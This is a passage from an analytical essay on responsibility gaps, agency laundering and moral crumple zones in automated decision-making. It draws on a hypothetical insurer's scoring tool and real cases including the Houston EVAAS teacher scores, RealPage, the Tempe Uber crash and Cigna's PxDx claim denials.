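### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only one of at least four responsibility gaps. Their types appear below, applied to the insurer.

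| Gap | What is missing | The insurer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame, since nobody could have predicted or prevented the harm | The tool's scores shift in a way that no reasonable test would have caught |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to one another | The doctor cannot tell the patient why the tool marked his claim |
| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can get from a public body | A public health fund uses the tool, and the supplier keeps its workings secret |
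| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to carry it out | The supplier's engineers think that wrong refusals are the insurer's concern |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the culpability gap is older than learning machines. Companies and bureaucracies already produced it through the problem of many hands, and AI adds opacity and unpredictability. They worry that people who can regularly excuse themselves will take less care, that victims will find it harder to get compensation, and that an angry public may look for a scapegoat.

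The public accountability gap has more to do with how governments reorganise their work around software. Officials who dealt with citizens directly had some discretion over their cases. When a government automates decisions on these cases, much of that discretion moves to the people who turn the law into software and the analysts who handle the data. They often work for private contractors, and parliaments and courts seldom see what they do. A citizen with a wrong entry in her file may not know which of several organisations put it there.

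Only the culpability gap is a responsibility gap in the strict sense. In the other three, someone could usually have explained the decision or prevented the harm, but nobody asked, equipped or required them to. The wider list helps an organisation see what to repair, but it is less useful for deciding whether anybody is to blame, and it makes it easier to call any failure to respond a "gap".

### Replies to the gap argument

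Some philosophers deny that AI creates a new responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility covers several practices, and that these can still have a target when a machine is involved. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer defend our everyday ideas of responsibility against the claim that new technology defeats them. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues more modestly that using autonomous systems does not necessarily lead to a gap.

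Schmitz and Bryson, writing about public bodies, call a structure that lets responsibility dissipate an ethics sink. More precisely, it is a responsibility gap that people have hidden by treating something as a moral agent when it is not one. They argue that ethics sinks result from design decisions about the technology and the institution, and that a public body can avoid them. It should keep clear and just lines of accountability that end in people, make sure that people can verify what the AI system produces, and use AI only where it harms neither the faithful execution of the law nor the long-term stability of the state. The people at the end of those lines must have real discretion as well as something to lose. Someone who has something to lose but no real discretion is in what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

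Accountability is still possible when a public body uses AI. The body can decide in advance that a named official will answer for every refusal, give her the staff to check them, and overrule the tool when she asks. This does not quite answer Matthias, who asked whether anyone deserves blame. If the tool fails even though the official did everything right, she still owes the patient an explanation and a remedy, but blaming her would be unfair.

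Good records are an obvious part of such a design, but Heilbrunn (2026) warns in an unrefereed paper, *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, that organisations can mistake them for the whole of it. He distinguishes accountability from auditability, the ability to reconstruct how a decision came about. In his example, a company rejects a job applicant. The data scientist, the software supplier, the recruiter, the manager and the compliance officer can each explain their own step, and the company can document all of them, but nobody answers for the rejection. Heilbrunn also claims that accountability shrinks as traceability grows. He supports this only with illustrations, and it is hard to believe as a general rule, because a forum with no records can hardly question anyone. His distinction between accountability and auditability holds up without this claim.

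Other philosophers accept that there may be responsibility gaps but question whether they are bad. Peter Königs doubts that anyone has shown them to be a serious problem. John Danaher argues that some are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which they will wrong somebody whatever they do, and Danaher sees an advantage in letting a machine relieve them of part of that burden. A hospital that has to ration organs might be an example. The insurer's case is different, since a wrongful refusal is a mistake that a careful reader could have avoided.

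Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a related argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse although everybody took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if it reduces the total risk, the risk to each person is as small as possible, and the failure rate is as low as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable but think this argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has yet settled what it means for a system that behaves in unforeseen ways and whose manufacturer, programmer and user all influence it. Even so, Simpson and Müller's test is demanding, and the insurer would fail it, because hiring more doctors would lower the error rate and because the patients run the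 risk while the insurer keeps the savings.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would rather prevent responsibility gaps by designing for meaningful human control, an idea that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven. Under its tracking condition, the whole system of people and machines must respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. Under its tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and appreciates her own moral responsibility for it. The insurer's tool fails the tracking condition if it marks claims because they are expensive, when the proper reason for a refusal is that a cheaper treatment would work as well. The arrangement also fails the tracing condition if the doctor does not know the error rate and the claims director thinks the supplier is responsible for the tool.

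These conditions fit the insurer well because they apply to the staffing and the cut-off as much as to the software. They leave open how much the person at the end of the trace has to understand, which is a serious question when the supplier has built on another company's model. Matthias could also reply that the conditions don't refute his claim that society must either do without certain machines or live with the gap, because someone who insists on meaningful human control has chosen to do without the machines that cannot meet the conditions.

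### Is accountability sometimes unachievable?

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) makes the most pessimistic recent claim, that in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions nobody can be accountable, whatever effort anyone makes. According to the paper, earlier writers treated failures of accountability as obstacles that better standards, audits and institutions could remove. The paper compares being accountable with being a company director. Expertise doesn't make someone a director, because the position exists only where an institution has created it and given it to someone able to fill it. Where no such person is available, there is nobody to ask for an account.

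Nguyen and colleagues searched one database of academic papers, followed up citations and selected 15 papers. They then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals (13 technical, seven legal and seven who study AI in its social setting), which they had conducted for a broader project on accountability. From this they derived nine categories of unaccountability containing 20 themes. Some are familiar from Nissenbaum, such as the spread of responsibility along a supply chain. Others are newer, such as when an AI agent starts further agents faster than anyone can track them, or an organisation makes someone formally responsible without any authority to intervene. They turned each theme into a question, applied all 20 to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found 17 of the 20 conditions.

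The evidence is thin for such a strong claim. One author coded all the interviews. The others reviewed the codes and discussed disagreements, but the team reports no measure of how often two coders would have agreed. The interviewers had not designed their questions to find out when accountability is impossible. The search was for papers that use the word "unaccountable" or a variant of it, so those papers would be expected to describe many ways of being unaccountable. OpenClaw is a single case, which Nguyen and colleagues assessed using three public sources. They acknowledge that they chose the most autonomous agent publicly documented.

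The questions themselves also partly determine the score of 17. One asks whether the AI system has the characteristics of a natural person capable of bearing accountability, and another whether it can understand, experience or learn from consequences. On Nguyen and colleagues' view of machines, the answer to both is no for every AI system, including one that a hospital supervises closely. In the incident they discuss, an OpenClaw agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and nobody could identify its operator for more than a week. But the agent did have an operator, so the incident shows how hard it can be to find the person responsible, not that there was none.

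Nguyen and colleagues narrow the claim by placing the conditions on a continuum. An organisation can resolve some with existing measures, such as naming who is responsible for what. Most would require new rules, different liability or different incentives, which are possible in principle. Accountability is strictly impossible only where it would have to fall on something that lacks the necessary capacities, such as an AI system that cannot feel remorse. Their claim that no effort can succeed therefore covers only efforts that leave the arrangement as it is, which makes it much easier to accept and close to true by definition. The insurer's patient gains nothing from demanding an account from the tool, but the claims director is a person, and the insurer could change his duties immediately.

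The interviews produced two themes absent from the 15 papers. In eight coded passages, the professionals said that nobody can punish an AI system, but didn't give the legal or philosophical reasons that scholars give. Twenty passages concern people who build or run AI systems and have little or no contact with the standards meant for their work. Training could remedy some of that, but commercial secrecy is harder to remedy. One professor of computer science said that a company may treat what its AI is used for as almost a trade secret, because competitors would learn its target market. Nguyen and colleagues add that some organisations benefit from the absence of accountability and help to maintain it. One of their interviewees, a researcher on responsible AI, called this "accountability washing".

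## How an organisation can hide its responsibility behind a system

An organisation that benefits when nobody has to answer for a decision can avoid questions by putting a procedure between itself and the people who might ask them. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham call this agency laundering and compare it with money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with a legal business's takings to hide where it came from. In agency laundering, someone mixes her own decision with the work of a committee, a bureaucracy or a piece of software, so other people look in the wrong place for the reasons.

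### The chair and her committee

Rubel and colleagues imagine a department chair who wants to drop phlogiston studies, which concerns a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. She has the power to remove the courses herself, but she wants to avoid the anger of the colleagues who teach them. So she hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows agree with her. When supporters of phlogiston studies complain, she replies that the committee decided.

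On their definition, a person or organisation launders its agency when all five of these conditions hold:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It ensures that something else (a process, a person or another body) has some causal responsibility in that area.
3. Openly or by implication, it credits what this other thing does with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
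4. In doing so, it obscures how far it is itself causally responsible.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events in the area for which it is morally responsible.

The chair is responsible for the curriculum because looking after it is her job and she has the power to change it. By appointing the committee, she gives it a real causal role. Handing it the decision implies that the members will weigh the evidence and might surprise her, although she knows they won't. Her colleagues see that a committee deliberated, but not that she arranged the result. If they ask for her reasons, she explains why she delegated the decision without saying why she wanted the subject gone.

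Rubel and colleagues argue that the chair does wrong even if dropping phlogiston studies was the right decision and she looked after the curriculum well. In their view, being responsible largely means being open to demands for one's reasons, and she has kept her colleagues from asking for hers.

The fifth condition matters because many honest arrangements meet the other four. In a variant called "Democratic Chair", the chair again wants to drop the subject and knows it has so few supporters that any full committee would vote against it, but she delegates the decision because she believes in democratic government of the department. The committee still has a causal role, she still presents it as a fair way to decide, and its vote may still draw attention away from her own part in starting the review. But once she has explained why she delegated the decision, she has given her colleagues the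 account she owes them. Without the fifth condition, the definition would cover almost anyone who delegates a decision and can guess how the vote will go.

A colleague who teaches phlogiston studies might reasonably ask why she put it on the agenda. She can answer that question too without embarrassment, unlike the original chair.

### Uber, Houston and Loomis

Rubel and colleagues test their definition of laundering on similar cases, including Uber's use of its app to keep drivers working. The app may remind a driver that she is close to her goal of earning $50 in a shift, or offer her the next passenger before she has dropped off the current one. Critics call this manipulative. Rubel and colleagues think it isn't normally laundering, because drivers can see that Uber is urging them on and the company has openly said the practice is meant to encourage driving. They allow that it would be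 laundering if the techniques were so powerful that the decision to keep driving was no longer really the driver's own.

Uber also tells drivers when it expects "surge" prices, the higher fares it charges when there are many passengers and few drivers, but it doesn't guarantee them. If enough drivers respond, the shortage and the surge end, and a driver who has gone to Times Square on New Year's Eve on Uber's advice may get an ordinary fare. Travis Kalanick, who ran Uber at the time, said of surge pricing, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues call this laundering, because Uber designed the pay system, made the forecast and sent the prompt that helped to make the forecast wrong.

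Kalanick was right that demand affects the fare. A radio presenter who announces that a road is empty also helps to fill it, and she isn't hiding any responsibility. Uber differs from her because it sets the fare and its business needs more cars on the road.

The other comparison comes from the public sector. In 2012 the Houston Independent School District set out to dismiss its least effective teachers, whom it identified with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimates each teacher's contribution to pupils' results in annual tests. In the first three years, the district removed between 20 and 25 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The program was proprietary, so teachers could not check their scores. The district also refused to correct individual scores, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might have changed other teachers'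 scores. The teachers sued, and Rubel and colleagues report that a federal court agreed that the district had violated their right to due process.

The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But even a reliable measure of progress does not show how much a teacher contributed to it, and the American Statistical Association had warned in 2014 that rankings of teachers based on such estimates are unstable. The district told the teachers that they were ineffective, which the scores could not establish, and its defence of the program obscured its own decision to dismiss people on that basis.

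A Wisconsin judge also relied partly on proprietary software when he sentenced Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. The software, a risk assessment tool called COMPAS, scored Loomis as being at high risk of reoffending, though its developer had made clear that it was not for use in sentencing. The judge mentioned the score and gave Loomis a sentence in the maximum range, but he also gave reasons of his own, including Loomis's conduct under earlier supervision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must have independent reasons for a sentence. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the trial court did not launder its agency, and that the ruling makes it hard for other judges to do so.

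This conclusion is less secure than the one about Houston, because Rubel and colleagues admit that the judge may have found his independent reasons only after seeing the score. If he did, the score had more influence than he said, and a rule that requires independent reasons would not reveal it. The rule does ensure that a defendant faces a person who must defend the sentence. If the judge had written only that he agreed with the COMPAS report, Rubel and colleagues would call that laundering even if the sentence was right.

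### The insurer and the landlords

The health insurer in the running example meets the first two conditions, because its claims director is responsible for how it decides claims and the scoring tool helps determine which ones it refuses. Whether it meets the other three depends on what it tells the patient. If its letter attributes the refusal to an independent clinical assessment, the insurer credits the tool with qualities the tool may not have, and hides both the cut-off and how little time the doctor had. If the patient then complains and the insurer replies only that the assessment did not support his claim, it is laundering its agency.

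Now suppose the insurer tells him that its claims director set the cut-off, and explains how often the tool is wrong and who can reverse the refusal. The insurer is no longer hiding its responsibility, though it may still have wrongly denied him treatment.

A real dispute about apartment rents in the United States is harder to classify. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the Department of Justice and ten states allege that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases, which it pooled and used to recommend rents to all of them. Every morning a property manager could accept many recommendations at once, but she had to justify each one she rejected. A RealPage adviser saw her justification and, if he disagreed, took the matter to her superior. Landlords could also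 let the software accept recommendations automatically, by default up to a change of 3 per cent in a day or 8 per cent in a week. According to the department, RealPage trained its advisers to have an "accountability conversation" with clients who were reluctant to widen these limits and let the software set more of their rents.

A landlord is responsible for the rents it charges, and the software clearly influenced those rents. The renters' lawyers at the Saveri Law Firm (2023) alleged something close to laundering, namely that landlords could form a cartel "while claiming they are simply employing" revenue management software. But the federal allegations mostly concern the landlords' dealings with RealPage and one another. Showing laundering would also require knowing what landlords told tenants who asked why their rent had gone up.

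A landlord who blamed the software would often have been wrong. RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final price is within 1 per cent of it. By that definition, landlords accepted only 40 to 50 per cent of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. The department points out that more than 85 per cent of final prices were within 5 per cent of the recommendation, so the influence was strong. Still, someone working for the landlord had set many of those prices and could have explained them.

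The federal government and RealPage settled in November 2025. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported in May 2026 that a judge had approved the deal. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data to generate recommendations, apart from narrow exceptions, and may not impede a landlord who wants to reject one. A monitor will check its compliance for three years. The terms that the department announced in *Justice Department Requires RealPage to End the Sharing of Competitively Sensitive Information* include no payment.

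Renters sued separately. On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers, who deny wrongdoing. The order quoted in Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, dismisses only the claims against the companies that settled, although the article describes the lawsuit as settled. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants continue, and that the court has not ruled on whether the allegations are true.

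### Ways of hiding a decision

The department chair and Kalanick both attribute an outcome they chose to a neutral procedure, she to her committee and he to the market. The procedure usually plays some part in the result, so the claim is partly true and therefore hard to challenge. For example, the chair is accurate when she says "The committee voted against it."

Trade secrecy stops people from checking what the organisation tells them. Jenna Burrell, who studies information technology, distinguished three sources of opacity in a 2016 article on machine learning. Companies and governments may keep an algorithm secret on purpose, most people lack the training to read code, and some models combine so many variables that even a specialist cannot follow their reasoning in human terms. Disclosure removes the first source, and expert help can largely overcome the second, but neither removes the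 third.

An organisation can present secrecy as complexity by saying that nobody can explain a score when its supplier refuses to. One way to check is to ask whether an independent expert with full access could explain it. Houston's teachers lacked that access, so the district could not blame their difficulty on the complexity of the mathematics. The scores might still have been hard to explain, but nobody outside had the chance to try.

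Some organisations deliberately avoid knowing things because ignorance can be useful, for example to deny liability after something has gone wrong. The sociologist Linsey McGoey calls this strategic ignorance. In 2017 journalists at ProPublica found that advertisers on Facebook could target more than 2,200 people in a category called "Jew hater", which the company's software had generated from what users wrote in their profiles. Facebook's automated system suggested further categories to enlarge the audience, and the company approved the journalists' advertisement with minor changes. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, replied that Facebook had never intended or anticipated this use. Rubel and colleagues believe her, but they point out that Facebook wanted to sell advertising while employing as few people as possible to oversee it.

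Every organisation leaves some things unmeasured, so not all such ignorance is strategic. The insurer's ignorance would look strategic if somebody had offered to count the wrongful refusals and the claims director had declined. The legal doctrine of wilful blindness covers people who avoid finding out (see the section on companies and executives).

The last method is to keep no record of who set the parameters. The insurer's cut-off may have been the supplier's default, and two years later nobody remembers who accepted it. The claims director can then truthfully deny having chosen the number, although he could have changed it at any time. RealPage's 3 and 8 per cent limits allowed the same excuse, because a landlord could turn on automatic acceptance without any of its staff choosing a limit. The federal settlement requires each landlord to set its own limits, so someone there will have chosen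 them, although the requirement doesn't identify that person to tenants.

### Accountability sinks

An organisation may also deflect questions without anyone having planned it, through what Dan Davies calls an accountability sink. At the insurer, for example, the patient complains to the doctor who signed the letter, but the doctor can't move the cut-off, and the claims director, who can, never hears the complaint. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Davies argues that responsibility for decisions has become more diffuse since the Second World War.

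Rubel and colleagues are concerned with the wrong done to the person who asks for reasons and doesn't get them. Davies is at least as worried about the organisation, which stops receiving the information it needs to correct its mistakes. He draws on cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, and especially on the management theorist Stafford Beer. On this view, a claims director who never hears complaints has protected himself from blame but lost his best way to discover that the tool is failing on patients with a rare disease.

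The two ideas overlap, but neither includes the other. The chair's committee is both a sink and a means of laundering. A refund rule that a shop wrote in good faith can be a sink without anyone laundering responsibility, if the staff can't make exceptions and the managers have forgotten the rule exists. Calling something a sink therefore doesn't accuse anyone, so the term is useful to an outsider who can see that complaints go nowhere but can't see why.

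Vesa and Tienari offer a wider explanation in *Artificial intelligence and rationalized unaccountability*, an essay on how AI programs become objects of desire that promise to change organisations. They describe "rationalised unaccountability" as an ideological state in which people exert power and control through algorithms. If they are right, laundering is easy partly because managers and the public already expect software to be rational, so the organisation hardly needs to claim that the software is neutral. But an ideology has no single author, so blaming it for the insurer's refusal gives the claims director another way to avoid responsibility.

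### Does laundering need intent?

The word "laundering" suggests a deliberate act, like the chair's. Rubel and colleagues say that inadvertent laundering appears compatible with their definition, but they leave open how much it would matter morally. They distinguish laundering from masking, Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's term for hiding intentional discrimination behind data mining.

Their own example seems to count against this position. The chair and the democratic chair both appoint a committee and get the result they expected, and they differ only in motive. If motive separates laundering from honest delegation there, it is hard to see how somebody could launder by accident.

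One answer is that the chair's motive matters because an adequate account has to include her real reason for appointing the committee, and she leaves it out. Somebody else might leave out something important without meaning to. Houston's officials may have sincerely believed that the scores measured good teaching, but the dismissed teachers still received a faulty explanation and needed a better one.

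An organisation's intent should affect how much we blame it, but not whether it owes somebody a better account. If we call every incomplete explanation that mentions a computer "responsibility laundering", the term loses its force as an accusation. It seems fairer to call an unintended case a failure to account, and to keep the term for organisations that carry on after somebody has told them what is missing.

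### Telling concealment from confusion

Rubel and colleagues do not offer outsiders a test for telling concealment from confusion, but their cases suggest some things to check.

| What to check | Suggests confusion | Suggests concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Did insiders know the result in advance? | It surprised them too | They set up the procedure because they knew what it would produce |
| Do they ever overrule the system? | Nobody is sure who may do so | They overrule it for important customers and tell others that they can't |
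| What do they tell different audiences? | Everyone gets the same muddled account | They tell investors that they control the outcome and customers that they don't |
| What do they do once somebody points out the problem? | They investigate, and their account improves | They repeat the same answer and turn down cheap ways to find out more |

None of these signs is conclusive. A company may refuse to answer because its lawyers advise silence, or because it has promised its supplier confidentiality. Houston's refusal to correct individual scores looks like concealment, but correcting them would have been expensive. Several signs together are more convincing. The most useful evidence is usually in internal documents that an ordinary complainant can't obtain. For example, the Justice Department could quote a RealPage training document about getting clients to "accept all recommendations", which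 a tenant questioning her rent could not have obtained.

An organisation may also claim a responsibility gap. Rubel and colleagues adapt one of Matthias's examples, in which a toy robot injures a child while learning its way around a new home. In their version, the manufacturer sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. If the manufacturer then says that the learning process was too opaque for it to anticipate the injury, it is laundering, because it draws attention away from its incomplete testing. Selling the toy alone is not laundering, because it hides nothing about the manufacturer's role. Rubel and colleagues don't decide whether genuine gaps exist.

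### When delegation to a procedure is legitimate

Organisations can't decide every case from scratch, and people often have good reasons to prefer a fixed procedure to an official's discretion. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a post on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze accepts that a bank can usefully automate simple loan decisions, and that people can be biased as well as computers. But when a loan officer rejects an application, the applicant can ask for her reasons, tell her something she overlooked, or complain to her supervisor. A computer can take in only the kinds of information its designers allowed for, so an applicant may have no way to mention that he is a student who qualifies for a special offer. Goetze thinks this matters no matter how accurate the system is.

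Goetze proposes that the people who build and use a system should take responsibility for its decisions, much as parents take responsibility for a child's behaviour without having controlled it. They should explain its decisions, apologise for its mistakes and replace it if nobody can explain it. The last demand seems too strict where people can check the results without knowing how the system works, as Schmitz and Bryson recommend.

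How much explanation an organisation owes depends on what it promised. If a city allocates places at a popular school by lottery, a parent who asks why her daughter lost gets a complete answer when the city tells her that the girl's number didn't come up. The city must still explain why it chose a lottery and show that nobody rigged the draw, but it doesn't owe a reason specific to the child, because it never claimed to judge her. The insurer did claim to judge the patient's case, so it owes the patient more explanation than a score.

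Elections and referendums are harder to judge. Rubel and colleagues end with David Cameron, the British prime minister who called the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union partly to ease tensions within his own party. He later said that he regretted losing, but that he had promised the vote, his party had put it in its manifesto and Parliament had legislated for it. All of that is true, and a referendum has far more authority than a committee that a department chair has picked for its opinions. Rubel and colleagues leave readers to judge whether his account is adequate. It explains why he was entitled to hold the vote, but not why he wanted one.

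## The employee who signs off the machine's decisions

An approver can protect the person affected by a decision by noticing the AI system's mistakes. Her signature can also protect the people who run the organisation. When a decision turns out to be wrong, her name is on it, although she usually did not choose the system, set its limits or decide how many cases she has to handle. For example, a doctor signs an insurer's refusal letter, which does not mention the claims director.

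### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing in a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that in accidents with automated systems, the human operator often takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. She uses "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people attribute an outcome to somebody who had limited control over it, whether or not anyone intended this.

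Her main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft went into a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The nose was soon so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning came back whenever a pilot pushed the nose down, which is the correct response to a stall. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel that the other was doing the opposite. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

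The French investigators found several causes, including the feedback the crew received from the aircraft and the crew's training. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only late in its story that Airbus already knew these sensors could ice over. Airbus had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

Elish thinks aviation rules encourage this. In the United States, a federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and the courts have upheld this even though software now does most of the flying. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed.

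Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, and she is writing about how the press and the public assign blame, not about legal liability. In her counterexample, the Therac-25 overdoses, newspapers blamed the computer. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. The pilots of Flight 447 had some control, and Elish accepts that they should have had the knowledge and time to recover. Her complaint is that they took more than their share of the blame. A separate section covers experiments on how observers divide blame between people and machines.

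### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it ignored her earlier positions, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for a second in such situations, in case of a false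 alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because its radar might interfere with Uber's. This left Vasquez as the only protection against a software mistake.

Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It voted that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road. Her lawyers later said that she had been looking at a messaging program on her work phone and that the show was playing on a different phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

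The NTSB also listed contributing factors, several of them at Uber. About five months before the crash, the company had removed the second employee from its test cars, which allowed it to run more of them. It had cameras on the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, they found violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, so it had good reason to expect more. Its self-driving division had no manager whose only job was safety.

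The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. Researchers have found this in air traffic control and in simulated industrial monitoring, and the NTSB concluded that humans are "very poor" at watching an automated system for failures. The NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber (*U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe*, Insurance Journal, 2019).

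The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil claims for damages, so these findings had no direct legal consequences for Uber. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, a prosecutor in another county. In a letter dated 4 March 2019, she told the local office that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons, but she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

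Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because a crash was bound to happen with only one person in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Uber settled with Herzberg's family, as Meyer (2019) reported, and ended its testing in Arizona.

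Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, since she could have prevented the death by doing her job. But she was the only one who faced criminal punishment, and she had no say in how many people were in the car, whether anyone reviewed the recordings or when the brakes would work. Uber changed all of these after the crash. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second employee back in the car, left Volvo's braking switched on and installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds. It could at least have kept the second employee and watched the recordings before the crash.

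### Forty claims out of 400

Unlike Vasquez, the insurer's doctor does not have enough time to do her job. She has to approve 400 refusals in an eight-hour day, but a proper reading takes 12 minutes, so she can read only 40 claims. However she works, at least 360 of her approvals must rest on something other than a proper reading.

However she divides her time, she cannot read most of the claims properly. If she reads 40 properly, she has no time for the others. If she reads 20 properly, she has 240 minutes left for the other 380, or about 38 seconds each. If she spends the same time on each, she has 72 seconds per claim and reads none of them properly.

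*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) generalizes this calculation. It discusses companies where AI agents write software, automated tests check it and an engineer has to approve every change. It defines a responsibility vacuum as a situation where a decision has taken effect and nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. *G* is the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, and *H* is the number that a person can properly check. While *G* is no larger than *H*, the reviewer can understand what she approves. Once *G* exceeds *H* by a certain factor, τ, she no longer has time to work out what any one decision does, and she approves it because the tests passed. For the insurer, *G* is 400 a day and *H* is 40.

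They think adding more automated tests makes this worse because the reviewer will spend her limited attention on whatever is quickest to look at. They see three options. A company can slow the machines to a speed at which people can check the decisions, make somebody responsible for whole batches of decisions or for the system, or accept liability as an organisation and let the system decide.

Romanchuk and Bondar do not estimate τ for any workplace, and they say their argument only needs it to exist. Their examples are schematic. The arithmetic is sound given the numbers, but the claim that understanding collapses suddenly at a threshold is doubtful. The insurer's doctor could keep reading 40 claims a day however many arrived, so the share of refusals she understands would fall gradually, from all of them at 40 a day to a tenth at 400. It would collapse only if she divided her time evenly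 among all the claims. Their point about tests also concerns understanding rather than accuracy, and a patient might be better off with a good automated check and a doctor who understands less.

The word "vacuum" can also mislead. Nobody with authority over each hurried refusal understood it, but the claims director has authority over the arrangement and can see what is wrong with it by dividing 480 by 12. One of Romanchuk and Bondar's conditions for a vacuum is that the organisation favours speed over careful checking, and somebody in the organisation makes that choice.

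### The doctors at Cigna

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. PxDx compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis, and Cigna's doctors could use it to refuse claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Becker's summary of the findings, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, reports that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said that refusing 50 at a time took ten seconds. One medical director refused about 60,000 claims in a month, according to an extract in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*.

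Doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each of the 300,000 refusals, or about 100 hours in total. The invented insurer's doctor takes 72 seconds, sixty times as long. The real figures come from the company's internal records, so they are much better evidence about approval at scale than Romanchuk and Bondar's argument. They do not show how many of the refusals were wrong, and a mismatch between two codes may not take long to confirm. But they make it hard to believe that a doctor exercised medical judgement on each claim.

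Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to pay for certain routine screenings faster, by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes. A former official who helped devise the programme told ProPublica that his team thought it might be in a legal grey zone, but that the company's lawyers had said it was OK. If so, the people who could have stopped the practice were far senior to the doctors who signed off the decisions.

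Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that state law required individual review of their claims. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports that the company called the suit baseless and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. At the end of March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), but ruled that the plaintiffs had not alleged enough to support their claim for denied benefits. He also accepted that three of them lacked standing to challenge PxDx, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* explains. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named.

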